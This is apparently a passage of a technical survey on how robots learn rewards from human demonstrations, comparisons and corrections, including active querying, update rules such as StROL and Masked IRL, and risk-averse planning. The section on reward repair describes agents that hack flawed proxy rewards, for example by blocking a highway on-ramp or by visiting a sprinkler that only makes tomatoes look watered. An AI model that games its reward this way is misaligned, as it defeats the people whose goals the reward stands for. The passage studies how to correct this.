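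The mean change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 when it gave no guidance, and −0.016 when it showed its trajectory. The advantage of naming the feature over each of the other conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. The scale spans the full range of rewards among the test trajectories, so +0.021 is an improvement of about 2% of that range. New demonstrations in the other two conditions made the robot slightly worse.

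Most of the gain depended on the separate weighting. Without it, the demonstrations from people who heard the explanation gave −0.017, almost the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what people were concentrating on. The study therefore supports using the explanation and the weighting together, but gives only weak evidence that the explanation alone made the demonstrations more useful.

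After the explanation, people usually reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching the robot's trajectory they often misidentified the problem. The explanation also led them to relax their control over the other features. But their average scores on the named feature were barely higher than with no guidance, rising from 0.412 to 0.418 for distance to the person and from 0.378 to 0.380 for distance to the laptop. This was partly because the request was ambiguous. Some people thought they should show the robot a safe working distance from the laptop and moved closer to it, while others thought they should stay as far away as possible.

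The study also made the robot's problem easier than it would be in a home. The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis every time and told participants that all four features mattered. Nobody was indifferent, so the study could not show whether ASQ distinguishes indifference from inattention. An indifferent owner who hears "focus on the distance to the laptop" may well keep a consistent distance to be helpful, and the robot would then learn a preference she doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest having the robot ask whether the feature matters before it requests any demonstrations, which would help with this problem.

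### What carries over to corrections

All these experiments used demonstrations of the whole task. Corrections are ambiguous in the same way, and the same remedy applies of naming a feature and asking about it. The variance test would be harder to transfer, because a corrected trajectory is still mostly the robot's own plan. If the arm passes 40 cm from its owner every morning and she pushes it only to protect her laptop, its distance from her may hardly vary. The test would then indicate that she had been controlling the distance carefully, when the robot's planner had kept it constant.

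A designer could instead build the reference distributions from simulated corrections, or look at how pushes change each feature rather than at its final value. Either method would still need more than two or three pushes. Both would also be less reliable when features move together, because ASQ treats their variances as independent. For example, when the laptop is beside the person, someone who carefully guards the laptop also keeps a steady distance from the person, so both features look well taught.

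In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) try to separate such features by letting people rearrange the room. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until she finds the motion acceptable. Since the robot's path doesn't change, only the object she moved can explain the edit. In the earlier laptop-and-person example, pushes left the robot's probabilities at 60% for "laptop only", 20% for "person only" and 20% for "both". If the owner instead slides the laptop one unit away and stays where she is, $\Delta\phi = (1, 0)$, and with the same $\beta$ of 2 the probabilities become about 68%, 13% and 19%.

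In their test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. They taught the feature with traces, as in Feature Expansive Reward Learning. When they made the traces by moving the robot, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, a model that uses the arm's position relative to each object learned something close to the right feature. Two graph-based models learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original method didn't connect the feature with the laptop at all.

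Ngui and colleagues also let the teacher express indifference directly. In another task, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. For the closed cup they supplied "no preference" traces, which train a model to give every point on the trace the same value. The graph-based models trained on these traces came close to zero error on the closed cup. A robot that gets such a signal doesn't have to guess what free variation means. But the researchers made all the traces themselves, and have yet to study whether ordinary people would think to move the laptop or to mention what they don't care about.

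### Letting the robot ask the questions

If the owner was too busy keeping the cup level to think about the laptop, asking her to demonstrate again gives her the same difficult job. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot choose pairs of trajectories for her to compare, based on its diagnosis of the earlier teaching.

Ordinary active learning would start from the posterior after the demonstrations. That posterior can be wrong about neglected features, so the robot wastes its first questions undoing what it should never have learned. The new method approximates the posterior with a normal distribution and then edits it according to the diagnosis:

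| Diagnosis of the feature | Where the new prior centres its weight | How strongly the prior holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As strongly as the demonstrations did |
| Underspecified | Zero | Not at all |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Strongly, in proportion to the language model's confidence |

The weights on the underspecified features can't grow without limit, because the weight vector's length is at most 1. For the irrelevant features, the researchers ask the language model ten times and use the share of "irrelevant" votes. A unanimous vote holds a feature's weight at zero about as firmly as the demonstrations hold the weight of a typical well-taught feature. This is less drastic than ASQ's filter, which removes the feature altogether, because enough answers can still move the weight away from zero.

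The robot then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should tell it the most about $w$. If $q$ is the person's answer, the expected information is

$$I(w; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(q \mid w)\bigr],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict now but could predict if it knew her reward. A question that she would answer by tossing a coin is unpredictable too, but it has no value, because knowing her reward wouldn't help to predict the answer.

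In the earlier example with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the information gained depends heavily on which two paths she compares. Two paths that differ by the same amount in distance from the laptop and from the person give 0 bits, because all three rewards predict the same answer. Two paths that differ only in distance from the person, by three units, give 0.23 bits. If one path is a unit farther from the laptop but three units closer to the person, the comparison gives 0.57 bits, because she has to trade one distance against the other.

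In simulated kitchen and coffee tasks, the edited prior led to 13.0% higher reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where a robot carried a pointed utensil near a stove. The robot had been poorly taught about its distance from a person and where the utensil pointed. The normal approximation alone did worse than the standard method, so the improvement came from the edits. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features.

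### When the diagnosis or the question is too narrow

Discarding information is harmful if the diagnosis is wrong. If the owner taught the robot well about height but the robot infers that she neglected it, the new prior resets the weight on height to zero. The robot then starts out worse than it needed to and has to use questions to relearn what she had already taught it. The method doesn't revise its diagnosis as answers arrive.

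Naming the neglected feature before each question caused a different problem, because the simulated person then ignored everything else when answering. With one neglected feature, performance rose quickly and then fell as the robot asked more questions. The robot learned from each answer that distance from the laptop mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with height or tilt. Because the total length of the weights was at most 1, the growing laptop weight shrank the others, much as in the earlier three-reward example.

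With the standard prior, the robot's simulated performance leveled off lower with explanations than without them. The robot could probably avoid this by asking narrow questions first and broader ones later, but Merker and colleagues leave open when it should switch. They also point out that changing the instructions midway might confuse people.

Another 12 people answered ten comparisons for each feature in a simulated coffee task, with and without the edited prior and with and without explanations. The edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and they helped more together than separately. Unlike in simulation, explanations improved the results even with the standard prior, perhaps because real people don't completely ignore the other features when asked to focus on one. One participant said they weren't "sure how much to prioritize" the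 named feature over the rest.

These participants also reported less workload when they got explanations. They reported much less physical effort than the people who had guided the real arm in the previous study (3.8 versus 31.7 on a 100-point scale), though their total workload was not significantly lower. As before, the researchers told everyone all four goals and gave the robot the correct diagnosis. A simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed teaching. The study is good evidence that the robot can use a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't show how often the robot would make one from a real person's teaching.

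### Where to ask, and in what form

Other kinds of feedback are sometimes a better use of the owner's time than comparisons. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot chooses among several kinds, including approval, rankings, demonstrations and corrections. The robot is given its main task but isn't told which side effects people object to, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal.

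The robot groups similar situations together and asks at least one question about each group. It then asks more about the groups where people's answers contradicted its predictions. Covering every group helps find preferences that nobody has taught, because a robot that asks only along its usual route will miss objections to what it might do elsewhere. The robot chooses the form of each question based on how informative each kind of feedback has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond.

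Across three simulated tasks, corrections alone reduced side effects with relatively few interventions, but somebody had to watch the robot constantly. Other kinds of feedback often worked better in combination, and the best order depended on the task. In the box-pushing task, for example, comparing the robot's actions with demonstrated ones before asking for corrections helped, but in the vase task, starting with corrections was better.

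Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people answer immediately and accurately. They also have the robot treat a correction as evidence that every action except the one the person chose is unacceptable in that situation. This lets the robot learn a lot from one correction, but the assumption would be badly wrong if the person had several good ways to save the vase and just used the nearest.

### Showing the robot what people reject

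A robot can't safely hold hot coffee over someone's lap to find out whether they mind, so Merker and colleagues showed their comparisons on a screen. If they had used a real arm with a safety filter, people would have seen only acceptable behaviour, and the robot would have learned little about unacceptable behaviour.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem for reward models in robotics. Developers train these models mostly on successful behaviour, because failures are expensive or dangerous to collect and researchers often delete the ones they get. A model trained on such data may learn that progress towards the goal is good without learning what can spoil it. In one of their videos, a robot lifts a lid and puts it on the table as instructed, but knocks it into a bowl on the way. All three reward models they tested kept giving the robot high scores.

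The researchers compared the models with human judgments of real robots. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs the way people did. For using tools, they matched people on only 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers also gave one of the models, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failure raised it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks.

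The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so it is unclear how much they would help with a kind of failure nobody had recorded. The model also generated the moment-by-moment scores. The researchers sampled ten sets of scores and kept one that ranked the two videos as people had.

Alternatively, the robot could estimate its own uncertainty and avoid whatever it is unsure about. Tian and colleagues reply that someone with only good examples can hardly check such estimates, because measuring how often a model wrongly approves of bad behaviour requires examples of bad behaviour. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, but a robot that has never seen coffee near a face can still detect that the situation is new, even if it can't estimate how likely its approval is to be wrong.

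Corrections supply some of the missing data. When a person pushes the robot, she rejects its plan and shows a version she prefers, so a system that stores only the corrected path discards the bad example. But people usually step in before the coffee spills, and they reject only what they notice. The bad behaviour in a set of corrections is therefore milder and more visible than the behaviour a designer would most want the data to include. Simulated comparisons can fill some of the gap if the robot has features that represent what goes wrong.

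### Preferences that form when someone asks

These methods all rely on the person having a weight on each feature before the robot asks, which a good enough question can reveal even if she was distracted when she taught the robot. For some features, she may have no such weight. Someone who has never had a machine carry coffee past her may have no view on whether 40 cm is better than 50 cm. If the robot asks, she will probably pick one, but her answer may depend on the wording, the two paths she was shown, or their order.

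Suppose the robot arm asks its owner what matters to her, and she says that her laptop should stay dry. It asks if anything else matters, and she says no. If she is accurately reporting a complete reward function, the robot can set every other weight to zero and carry the cup over her sleeping child. More likely, she was thinking of an ordinary morning, when keeping the laptop dry doesn't endanger the child. The robot should then ask about particular cases where protecting the laptop would put the child at risk. Her answer about the child would be new information, even though she had said nothing else mattered.

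Editing the prior to be uninformative about a neglected feature allows for such an answer, but the robot still treats the answer as a noisy measurement of a fixed weight. If a person prefers the wider path on Monday and the narrower one on Tuesday, the Boltzmann-rational model can explain this only as error or near-indifference. She may instead have changed her mind after thinking about the question, in which case her later answer should count more than her earlier one. The robot could repeat a few comparisons in different rooms and with different wording to see which answers last. This would leave fewer questions for other features, but it would reduce the risk of overfitting to a preference that the question itself created.

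For coffee, the usual assumption is often harmless. Most people don't want a hot drink near their face, even if they have never thought about it, and an owner who gives a careless answer can correct the arm the next day. The assumption is riskier when the robot can do things unlike anything the owner has experienced, because she is then least likely to have a settled preference and the robot has the least other evidence to check her answer against.

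## How can an update be kept from changing more than the correction warrants?

The owner of a coffee-carrying robot arm will often correct it with a push, without waiting for the robot to ask a question. The robot then has to decide which parts of its reward function to change. The push rarely gives enough information to decide this, so a designer who wants to limit the change has to make an assumption about which parts a correction should leave unchanged.

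### One feature per correction

The simplest assumption is that people correct one thing at a time. Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two researchers from Rice University turned this assumption into a learning rule in a paper introduced by the Center for Human-Compatible AI's short notice *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

The ordinary online rule changes the weight of every feature that moved. The new one finds the single feature $i$ that best matches the push and changes only that weight:

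$$\hat{w}_{i,\text{new}} = \hat{w}_{i,\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Delta\phi_i, \qquad \text{all other weights stay the same.}$$

If the features share a common scale, a simple choice of $i$ is the feature that changed most. After the earlier push that moved the cup away from the laptop and accidentally tipped it, the one-feature rule would update the reward for distance from the laptop but not for tilt.

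Losey and colleagues tested the restriction in the second of two user studies with a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm started with a wrong reward, and participants had to correct it partway through the task so that it would do the rest correctly. The researchers compared learning from every aspect of a push with learning only about the feature most correlated with the push. They report that the restriction makes learning more efficient by reducing unintended learning. Learning from every aspect also worked well in some settings, so the restriction matters mostly when pushes are imprecise.

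The rule fails if it picks the wrong feature. Suppose the owner wants to protect her laptop, but she is sitting just behind it, and her push moves the cup 0.5 units away from the laptop and 0.55 away from her. The robot attributes the whole push to distance from her. After three such pushes, starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on distance from her is 0.165 and the weight on distance from the laptop is still zero. More pushes from the same side would repeat the mistake. The ordinary rule would have given weights of 0.165 and 0.15, which might make the robot needlessly cautious about her but would at least protect the laptop.

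The restriction doesn't help with the missing features that Bobu and colleagues studied either. If the robot has no feature for what the person cares about, it will pick whichever known feature changed most. Someone who cares about four features also has to make at least four corrections, which is why later researchers describe the rule as slow.

### Steering noisy pushes towards likely preferences

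A push can also correct the right feature but be too strong. Suppose the robot's weight on closeness to a water pitcher is 0 and should be −1. An update to −0.8 is a clear improvement, and even −1.9 is slightly better than 0, but −2.5 is worse. The person then has to push the other way, and the robot's arm can swing between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues, in *StROL*, use a tool from control theory to describe when an update helps. Let $e = w^* - \hat{w}$ be the gap between the true weights and the estimate, and let the robot change its estimate by $\alpha v$. The error shrinks when

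$$\lVert e - \alpha v \rVert^2 < \lVert e \rVert^2, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \alpha\,\lVert v \rVert^2 < 2\, e \cdot v.$$

The update therefore must point at least partly towards the true weights, $w^*$, and must not be too long. A deployed robot can't check either condition because it has no access to $w^*$.

StROL addresses this by training on simulated people beforehand. The designer supplies a prior over what people might want and a model of how clumsily they push. The software draws true weights from the prior, finds the push that would best teach those weights, and adds noise to it. It then trains a small neural network $h$ so that the combined update $v = \Delta\phi + h$ meets the condition for as many of these pushes as possible. Mehta and colleagues keep $h$ no larger than the original update, so it can cancel or double that update but can't reverse it.

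In one of their examples, the prior has two peaks, because people either want the robot to keep the cup away from the space above the laptop or don't care. Under the ordinary rule, similar pushes can teach the robot quite different weights. After training, a range of pushes teaches it to avoid the laptop, and pushes in roughly the opposite direction teach it to ignore the laptop. The robot still learns the right reward when someone pushes a little too hard, if her preference is one of the two.

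Twelve people then taught a real robot arm three tasks as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent significantly less time correcting the arm with StROL than with the one-feature rule or the rule that shrinks updates when $\beta$ seems low, and the arm's final behaviour had significantly lower regret. With the other two rules, some participants pushed for a long time to little effect and others gave up after a few tries. But the researchers had put two of the three tasks in the prior, and the reported averages combine all three, so they don't show how well StROL learned the task that wasn't in the prior.

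The simulations tested StROL with a wrong prior. When simulated users of the arm had preferences that the designer hadn't anticipated, StROL did about as well as the ordinary rule (p = 0.40) and the one-feature rule (p = 0.30). A wrong model of people's clumsiness had a similar effect in a driving simulation. When people's actions had 50% noise and an equally large consistent bias, StROL was no longer significantly better than the ordinary rule (p = 0.051). But in the robot task, it kept its lead as people became noisier.

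A wrong prior looks harmless in these results partly because $h$ is limited. Mehta and colleagues warn that an unlimited $h$ could override the push and prevent people from teaching anything outside the expected preferences. But if $h$ is very small, StROL hardly changes anything. The designer has to balance the two, and Mehta and colleagues recommend a smaller $h$ if the prior or the model of people is unreliable.

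### Repairing a reward that someone has already written

Designers often begin with a reward they wrote by hand, called a *proxy* because it stands in for what people really want. They train a machine on it, watch the machine exploit it, and edit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the editing with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the proxy and trains a neural network $g$ to correct it for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ by an action $a$:

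$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Any reward fits this formula for some $g$, so only the way they train $g$ limits the repair. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a machine scores highly without doing what people wanted, come from proxies that give some behaviour too much reward.

In each round, the machine learns to maximise the current reward. Someone then compares its trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, a known way of doing the task such as an older controller. Writing $g(\xi)$ for the total correction along a trajectory, training minimises

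$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy agrees}}\bigl[g(\xi_1)^2 + g(\xi_2)^2\bigr] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy disagrees}}\bigl[g(\xi_{\text{preferred}})^2\bigr].$$

The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict the person's choices. The second keeps $g$ near zero on both trajectories if the proxy already ranked them as the person did. If the proxy ranked them the other way, the third keeps $g$ near zero on the preferred trajectory, so the way to fix the ranking with the least penalty is to lower the score of the rejected one.

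Suppose a proxy gives the coffee arm 2 points for a shortcut over the laptop, 1 for a path around the back of the table and 0 for the reference path. The arm takes the shortcut, and the owner says she prefers the reference path. Raising the reference path to 3 would fit her answer, but the arm would then keep following that path and never try the one around the back. Lowering the shortcut to −1 would fit her answer equally well, and the arm would try the back path next. If she dislikes that too, the next repair can lower its score.

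This is like banning one strategy after another, as in the Arbital article, except that the person compares each new plan with a known alternative. The method works quickly if the proxy overrates only a few things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a problem with $n$ options in which one comparison is enough to find the best one, while comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ comparisons on average.

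The two penalties weaken as evidence accumulates, so a proxy that proves wrong in other ways can still change. In practice, each $\lambda$ equals 10 divided by the number of compared pairs on which the proxy and the person agree.

### Thousands of comparisons, and a reference

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks whose hand-written rewards are known to go wrong:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What a machine trained on it does | Comparisons per round |
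|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Merging onto a highway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Goes to a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

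A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, with some noise. After two rounds (722 comparisons in the two smallest cases and 12,482 in the largest), the repaired reward led to better behaviour than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the highway task, it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative and outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. These results are averages over three random seeds, and graphs show how the methods compare.

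In the tomato task, the reward function learned from scratch overfit after 1,800 comparisons. In many of them, the better trajectory visited more tomatoes, so the learned function rewarded every entry into a tomato square. The agent therefore kept returning to the same tomato, although the true reward counted only the first visit.

Starting from the proxy wasn't enough either. Removing both penalties made behaviour worse and less stable in every task. Without them, the repaired reward gave high scores to whatever the reference policy did, so in the tomato task the agent went to the few tomatoes on the reference route and ignored the rest.

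The choice of reference policy mattered less than one might expect. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well as more sensible ones, because a reference policy is useful for doing different things from the machine's current plan. Using a random policy is convenient in a simulator, but its movements could be dangerous on a physical robot, such as a kitchen arm carrying hot coffee.

A random reference also makes the method's guarantee much less useful, because the guarantee is only that the repaired reward eventually leads to behaviour at least as good as the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data and people who never err in judging which trajectory comes closer to the best.

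The assumption behind the penalties fails when the proxy underrates something. Suppose the coffee example had a fourth path that the owner would like best but the proxy scores at 0.5. After the first repair, the arm takes the path around the back. If she prefers that to the reference path, she and the proxy agree, so the penalty discourages any further change and the arm never tries the path she would have liked most. The researchers describe a small example with this structure. A theoretical version of their method avoids this failure by deliberately exploring more, but the version they tested doesn't.

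In practice the damage was limited. When the tomato proxy was given negative scores for three of the nine tomatoes, the method needed more comparisons but eventually came close to the best behaviour. The method had a different weakness in the insulin task, where training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair process made the behaviour worse. This suggests that the reward still contained errors that had not been exploited during repair.

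The experiments didn't use physical corrections, but the idea carries over fairly naturally. A push already supplies a rejected plan and a preferred version, so it needs no separate reference policy. And since the arm picked the plan because it scored highest, a correction generally contradicts the reward the arm was planning with. Lowering the plan's score without changing the corrected path's score also fits the cautious reading of a correction as merely an acceptable recovery. The greater difficulty is the amount of data. Even the smallest tasks used 361 comparisons, made by pairing 19 trajectories with 19 others, and that is far more than anyone will supply by pushing an arm.

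### Marking parts of the scene as irrelevant

Sometimes the owner explains in words what she wants. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) assume that anything irrelevant to her instruction shouldn't affect the reward. (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.) They tested this with demonstrations paired with instructions, in a task where a robot arm hands over a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person.

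The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop. During training, the software adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward for changing:

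$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\,(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\bigr|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to number $j$. The full objective adds $\lambda L_{\text{mask}}$ to the usual penalty for failing to explain the demonstrations.

The effect is clearest when the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers. Hwang and colleagues draw the noise uniformly between 0 and 1, so its average is one half, and an irrelevant number with weight $w_j$ adds $|w_j|/2$ to the penalty at every moment. This is equivalent to a prior that favours a weight of zero for each number the language model marked as irrelevant, though strong enough evidence can still move the weight away from zero.

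The simulation covered 242 possible preferences, in which each of five features was desirable, undesirable or irrelevant (excluding the case where all five were irrelevant). A model that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as the masked model to choose between trajectories as accurately. On a real arm, where two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences, masks from the language model reduced regret by 44.8% compared with the model without masks. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%, so errors in the masks removed a noticeable part of the benefit.

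Crossing out a relevant number is a worse error than keeping an irrelevant one, which wastes some data but hides nothing. With clear instructions, the language model kept every relevant number, though about 21% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", about 47% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant, and it crossed out 9% of the relevant ones.

A second language model, GPT-5, tried to clarify the vague instructions by comparing each demonstration with the shortest path, and found the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. Clarification improved the masks overall. It reduced the irrelevant share to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers crossed out rose slightly, to 12%.

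Masking a relevant number does the most damage if the software sets it to zero. When the researchers tried this with the language model's masks, it performed badly, especially with more demonstrations, because the reward could no longer use the information that the mask had deleted. The softer penalty performed much better.

As with masking in FLEX, a mask can remove something that matters just because the owner never mentioned it. In the earlier laptop-and-person example, the robot gave a 40% probability to rewards under which distance from the person matters. After "Stay away from the laptop", a strict mask would remove that 40%, and the robot would be certain that only the laptop matters. If the owner's demonstrations also stayed far from the person, the penalty would counteract the only evidence that she cares about that distance.

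### Soft labels for rare comparisons

Reward models used to train language models also overfit. They learn from people's choices between responses, but often get worse at predicting new choices after a single pass through the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace this to pairs of options that people have compared only once or twice.

In one example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, there is a 27% chance that the person prefers the third option in that single comparison. If that happens, maximum likelihood estimates the third option to be infinitely better than the first, and a system that maximises the learned reward always picks the third, despite having excellent data about the other two.

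More data doesn't necessarily fix this. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a case in which the learned reward has at least a 9% chance of predicting new choices arbitrarily badly. The third option has a $1/n$ chance of appearing in each comparison, so it appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and 27% of 37% is about 10%.

Their remedy changes the labels as well as the scores. A label $y$ starts at 1 if the person preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. After each pass, it moves a little way towards the model's own prediction:

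$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,y_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\sigma(\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_2).$$

The scores for a pair that people have compared many times change quickly and capture the real pattern before the labels have softened much, whereas the label for a pair compared once drifts towards the model's initial guess before the scores have changed much.

A simplified version shows how much survives. Let $d$ be the difference between two options' scores, starting at zero, with one of the scores held fixed. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons and $\bar{y}$ the share that the first option won. At each small step, the gap between the average label and the prediction raises $d$ at a rate proportional to $n$ and lowers the average label at rate $\eta$. If $\kappa$ is the step size for the scores divided by $\eta$, then $d/(\kappa n)$ plus the average label never changes. Training stops when the label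 equals the prediction $\sigma(d)$, so

$$d = \kappa\, n\,\bigl(\bar{y} - \sigma(d)\bigr).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the pair that people compared 1,000 times ends with a difference of about 0.95, close to the true value of 1. The pair with one wrong answer ends with a difference of −0.05 instead of minus infinity, so the first option still ranks highest.

This equation also gives the most probable $d$ under a normal prior centred on zero with variance $\kappa$. The earlier coffee example, with three identical corrections, is the case where $\kappa = 1$ and $n = 3$. In this simplified setting, soft labels have the same effect as this prior, and the designer sets its strength by choosing two learning rates.

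Zhu and colleagues report that the method improves reward training with neural networks as well as in small examples like this one. It assumes that a rare comparison is probably unreliable. That is reasonable if the comparison is rare by accident of data collection, but some corrections are rare because people make sure the mistake doesn't happen twice. If the arm carries hot coffee across the owner's lap once and she pushes it away, the robot, with the same $\kappa$, assigns only a 51% probability to her preferring the other path next time. When a robot has received only three pushes in all, every comparison is rare, so the method treats them all as probably unreliable.

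### Different answers from the same pushes

A robot can also learn more from each correction instead of less. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) train neural networks without a list of features. Their software makes slightly altered copies of the path a person showed and assumes that her path is better than every copy. One push yields many comparisons, and the robot can learn a task that nobody anticipated. But this relies on the stronger reading of a correction, so if she stopped pushing only because the arm was heavy, many of those comparisons will mislead the robot.

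The three ambiguous pushes in the laptop-and-person example show how much these choices matter.

| Method | What it tries to leave unchanged | What the robot is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per correction | Every weight except one | Only one of the two matters, whichever seemed to move more |
| StROL | Its expectations about what people want | Whichever of the expected preferences fits the pushes |
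| Reward repair | The scores of preferred behaviour | The rejected plan was bad, for reasons that depend on the network $g$ |
| Masked IRL, told "Stay away from the laptop" | Anything the instruction doesn't concern | Only the laptop matters |
| Soft labels | The scores of rarely compared options | Almost nothing |

Each method uses a prior where evidence is missing, so each can infer more than the correction supports. The one-feature rule may attribute the correction to a single cause, StROL may favor a preference the designer happened to think of, and a mask may base the update on whatever the owner happened to say. Reward repair may treat a good but underrated path as a bad one. Soft labels limit changes to the reward, but the robot then keeps acting on its starting scores, which are also guesses.

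The methods also differ in how easily later evidence can correct them. The penalties in reward repair fade, and repeated comparisons gradually outweigh soft labels. The one-feature rule would learn about the person as soon as a push changed only the distance from her. Later evidence can't correct a mask that sets numbers to zero, and how far it can correct StROL depends on how large the designer allowed $h$ to be.

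A robot that gets only a few corrections may never receive enough later evidence to correct its prior, so it matters whether someone can inspect the prior beforehand. The informed prior that Merker and colleagues use to choose questions specifies which weights it holds and how firmly. The prior in StROL is spread through a trained network, and the prior in soft labels is the ratio of two learning rates. A mask is at least a list that the owner can read, so she might notice that it omits her.

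## How should the learner act while its reward is uncertain?

However carefully a robot updates its reward, it may have to carry the coffee across the table before it knows what its owner minds. Suppose it has the same posterior as in the laptop-and-person example. It can take the middle path between them or move closer to the person. The slanted path is 1 unit farther from the laptop than the middle path and 0.2 units closer to the person. The close path is 3 units farther from the laptop and 2 units closer to the person. These are the scores relative to the middle path:

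| Path | Laptop only (60%) | Person only (20%) | Both (20%) | Average | Worst case | Average of the worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.75 |
| Slanted | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the close path, one that maximises worst-case reward takes the middle path, and one that maximises average reward over the worst 40% of cases takes the slanted path.

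Maximising the average reward ignores much of the information in the posterior. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that it is equivalent to planning with the mean reward. Here the mean weights are 0.7 for the laptop and 0.3 for the person, so the close path has a mean reward of $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 2 = 1.5$. Any other posterior with the same mean would lead to the same choice, however uncertain it was.

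The average of the worst cases is known as *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use it in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, with a definition that also works for a finite list of rewards:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{c}\Bigl(c - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,c - X)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

$X$ is a path's score under a reward drawn from the posterior, and $1-\alpha$ is the fraction of cases counted as worst. For the slanted path with $\alpha = 0.6$, the best $c$ is 0.4, which gives $0.4 - 2.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.1$.

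Their method, BROIL, maximises $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the average. In the coffee example, the robot switches from the slanted path to the close path when $\lambda$ rises above about 0.5. The right setting depends on how bad a mistake would be. Brown and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

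### The worst case depends on the zero point

The scores in the table are relative to the middle path. If the designer measures them against the close path instead, the close path scores 0 under every reward. The worst scores of the slanted and middle paths become −2 and −3, so a robot that chooses by worst score now takes the close path. A robot that chooses by the worst 40% also switches to the close path, and only the ranking by average stays the same.

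Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried several reference points, including the robot's starting state and the average features of its behaviour in training. The training features worked best in their initial comparison, which they think is because the training and test environments were similar. For a robot that learns from corrections, a natural choice is a path the owner has already accepted. But she may have accepted it when nobody was sitting beside the laptop, so it may be a poor reference point when someone is.

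### Tracking uncertainty with a Kalman filter

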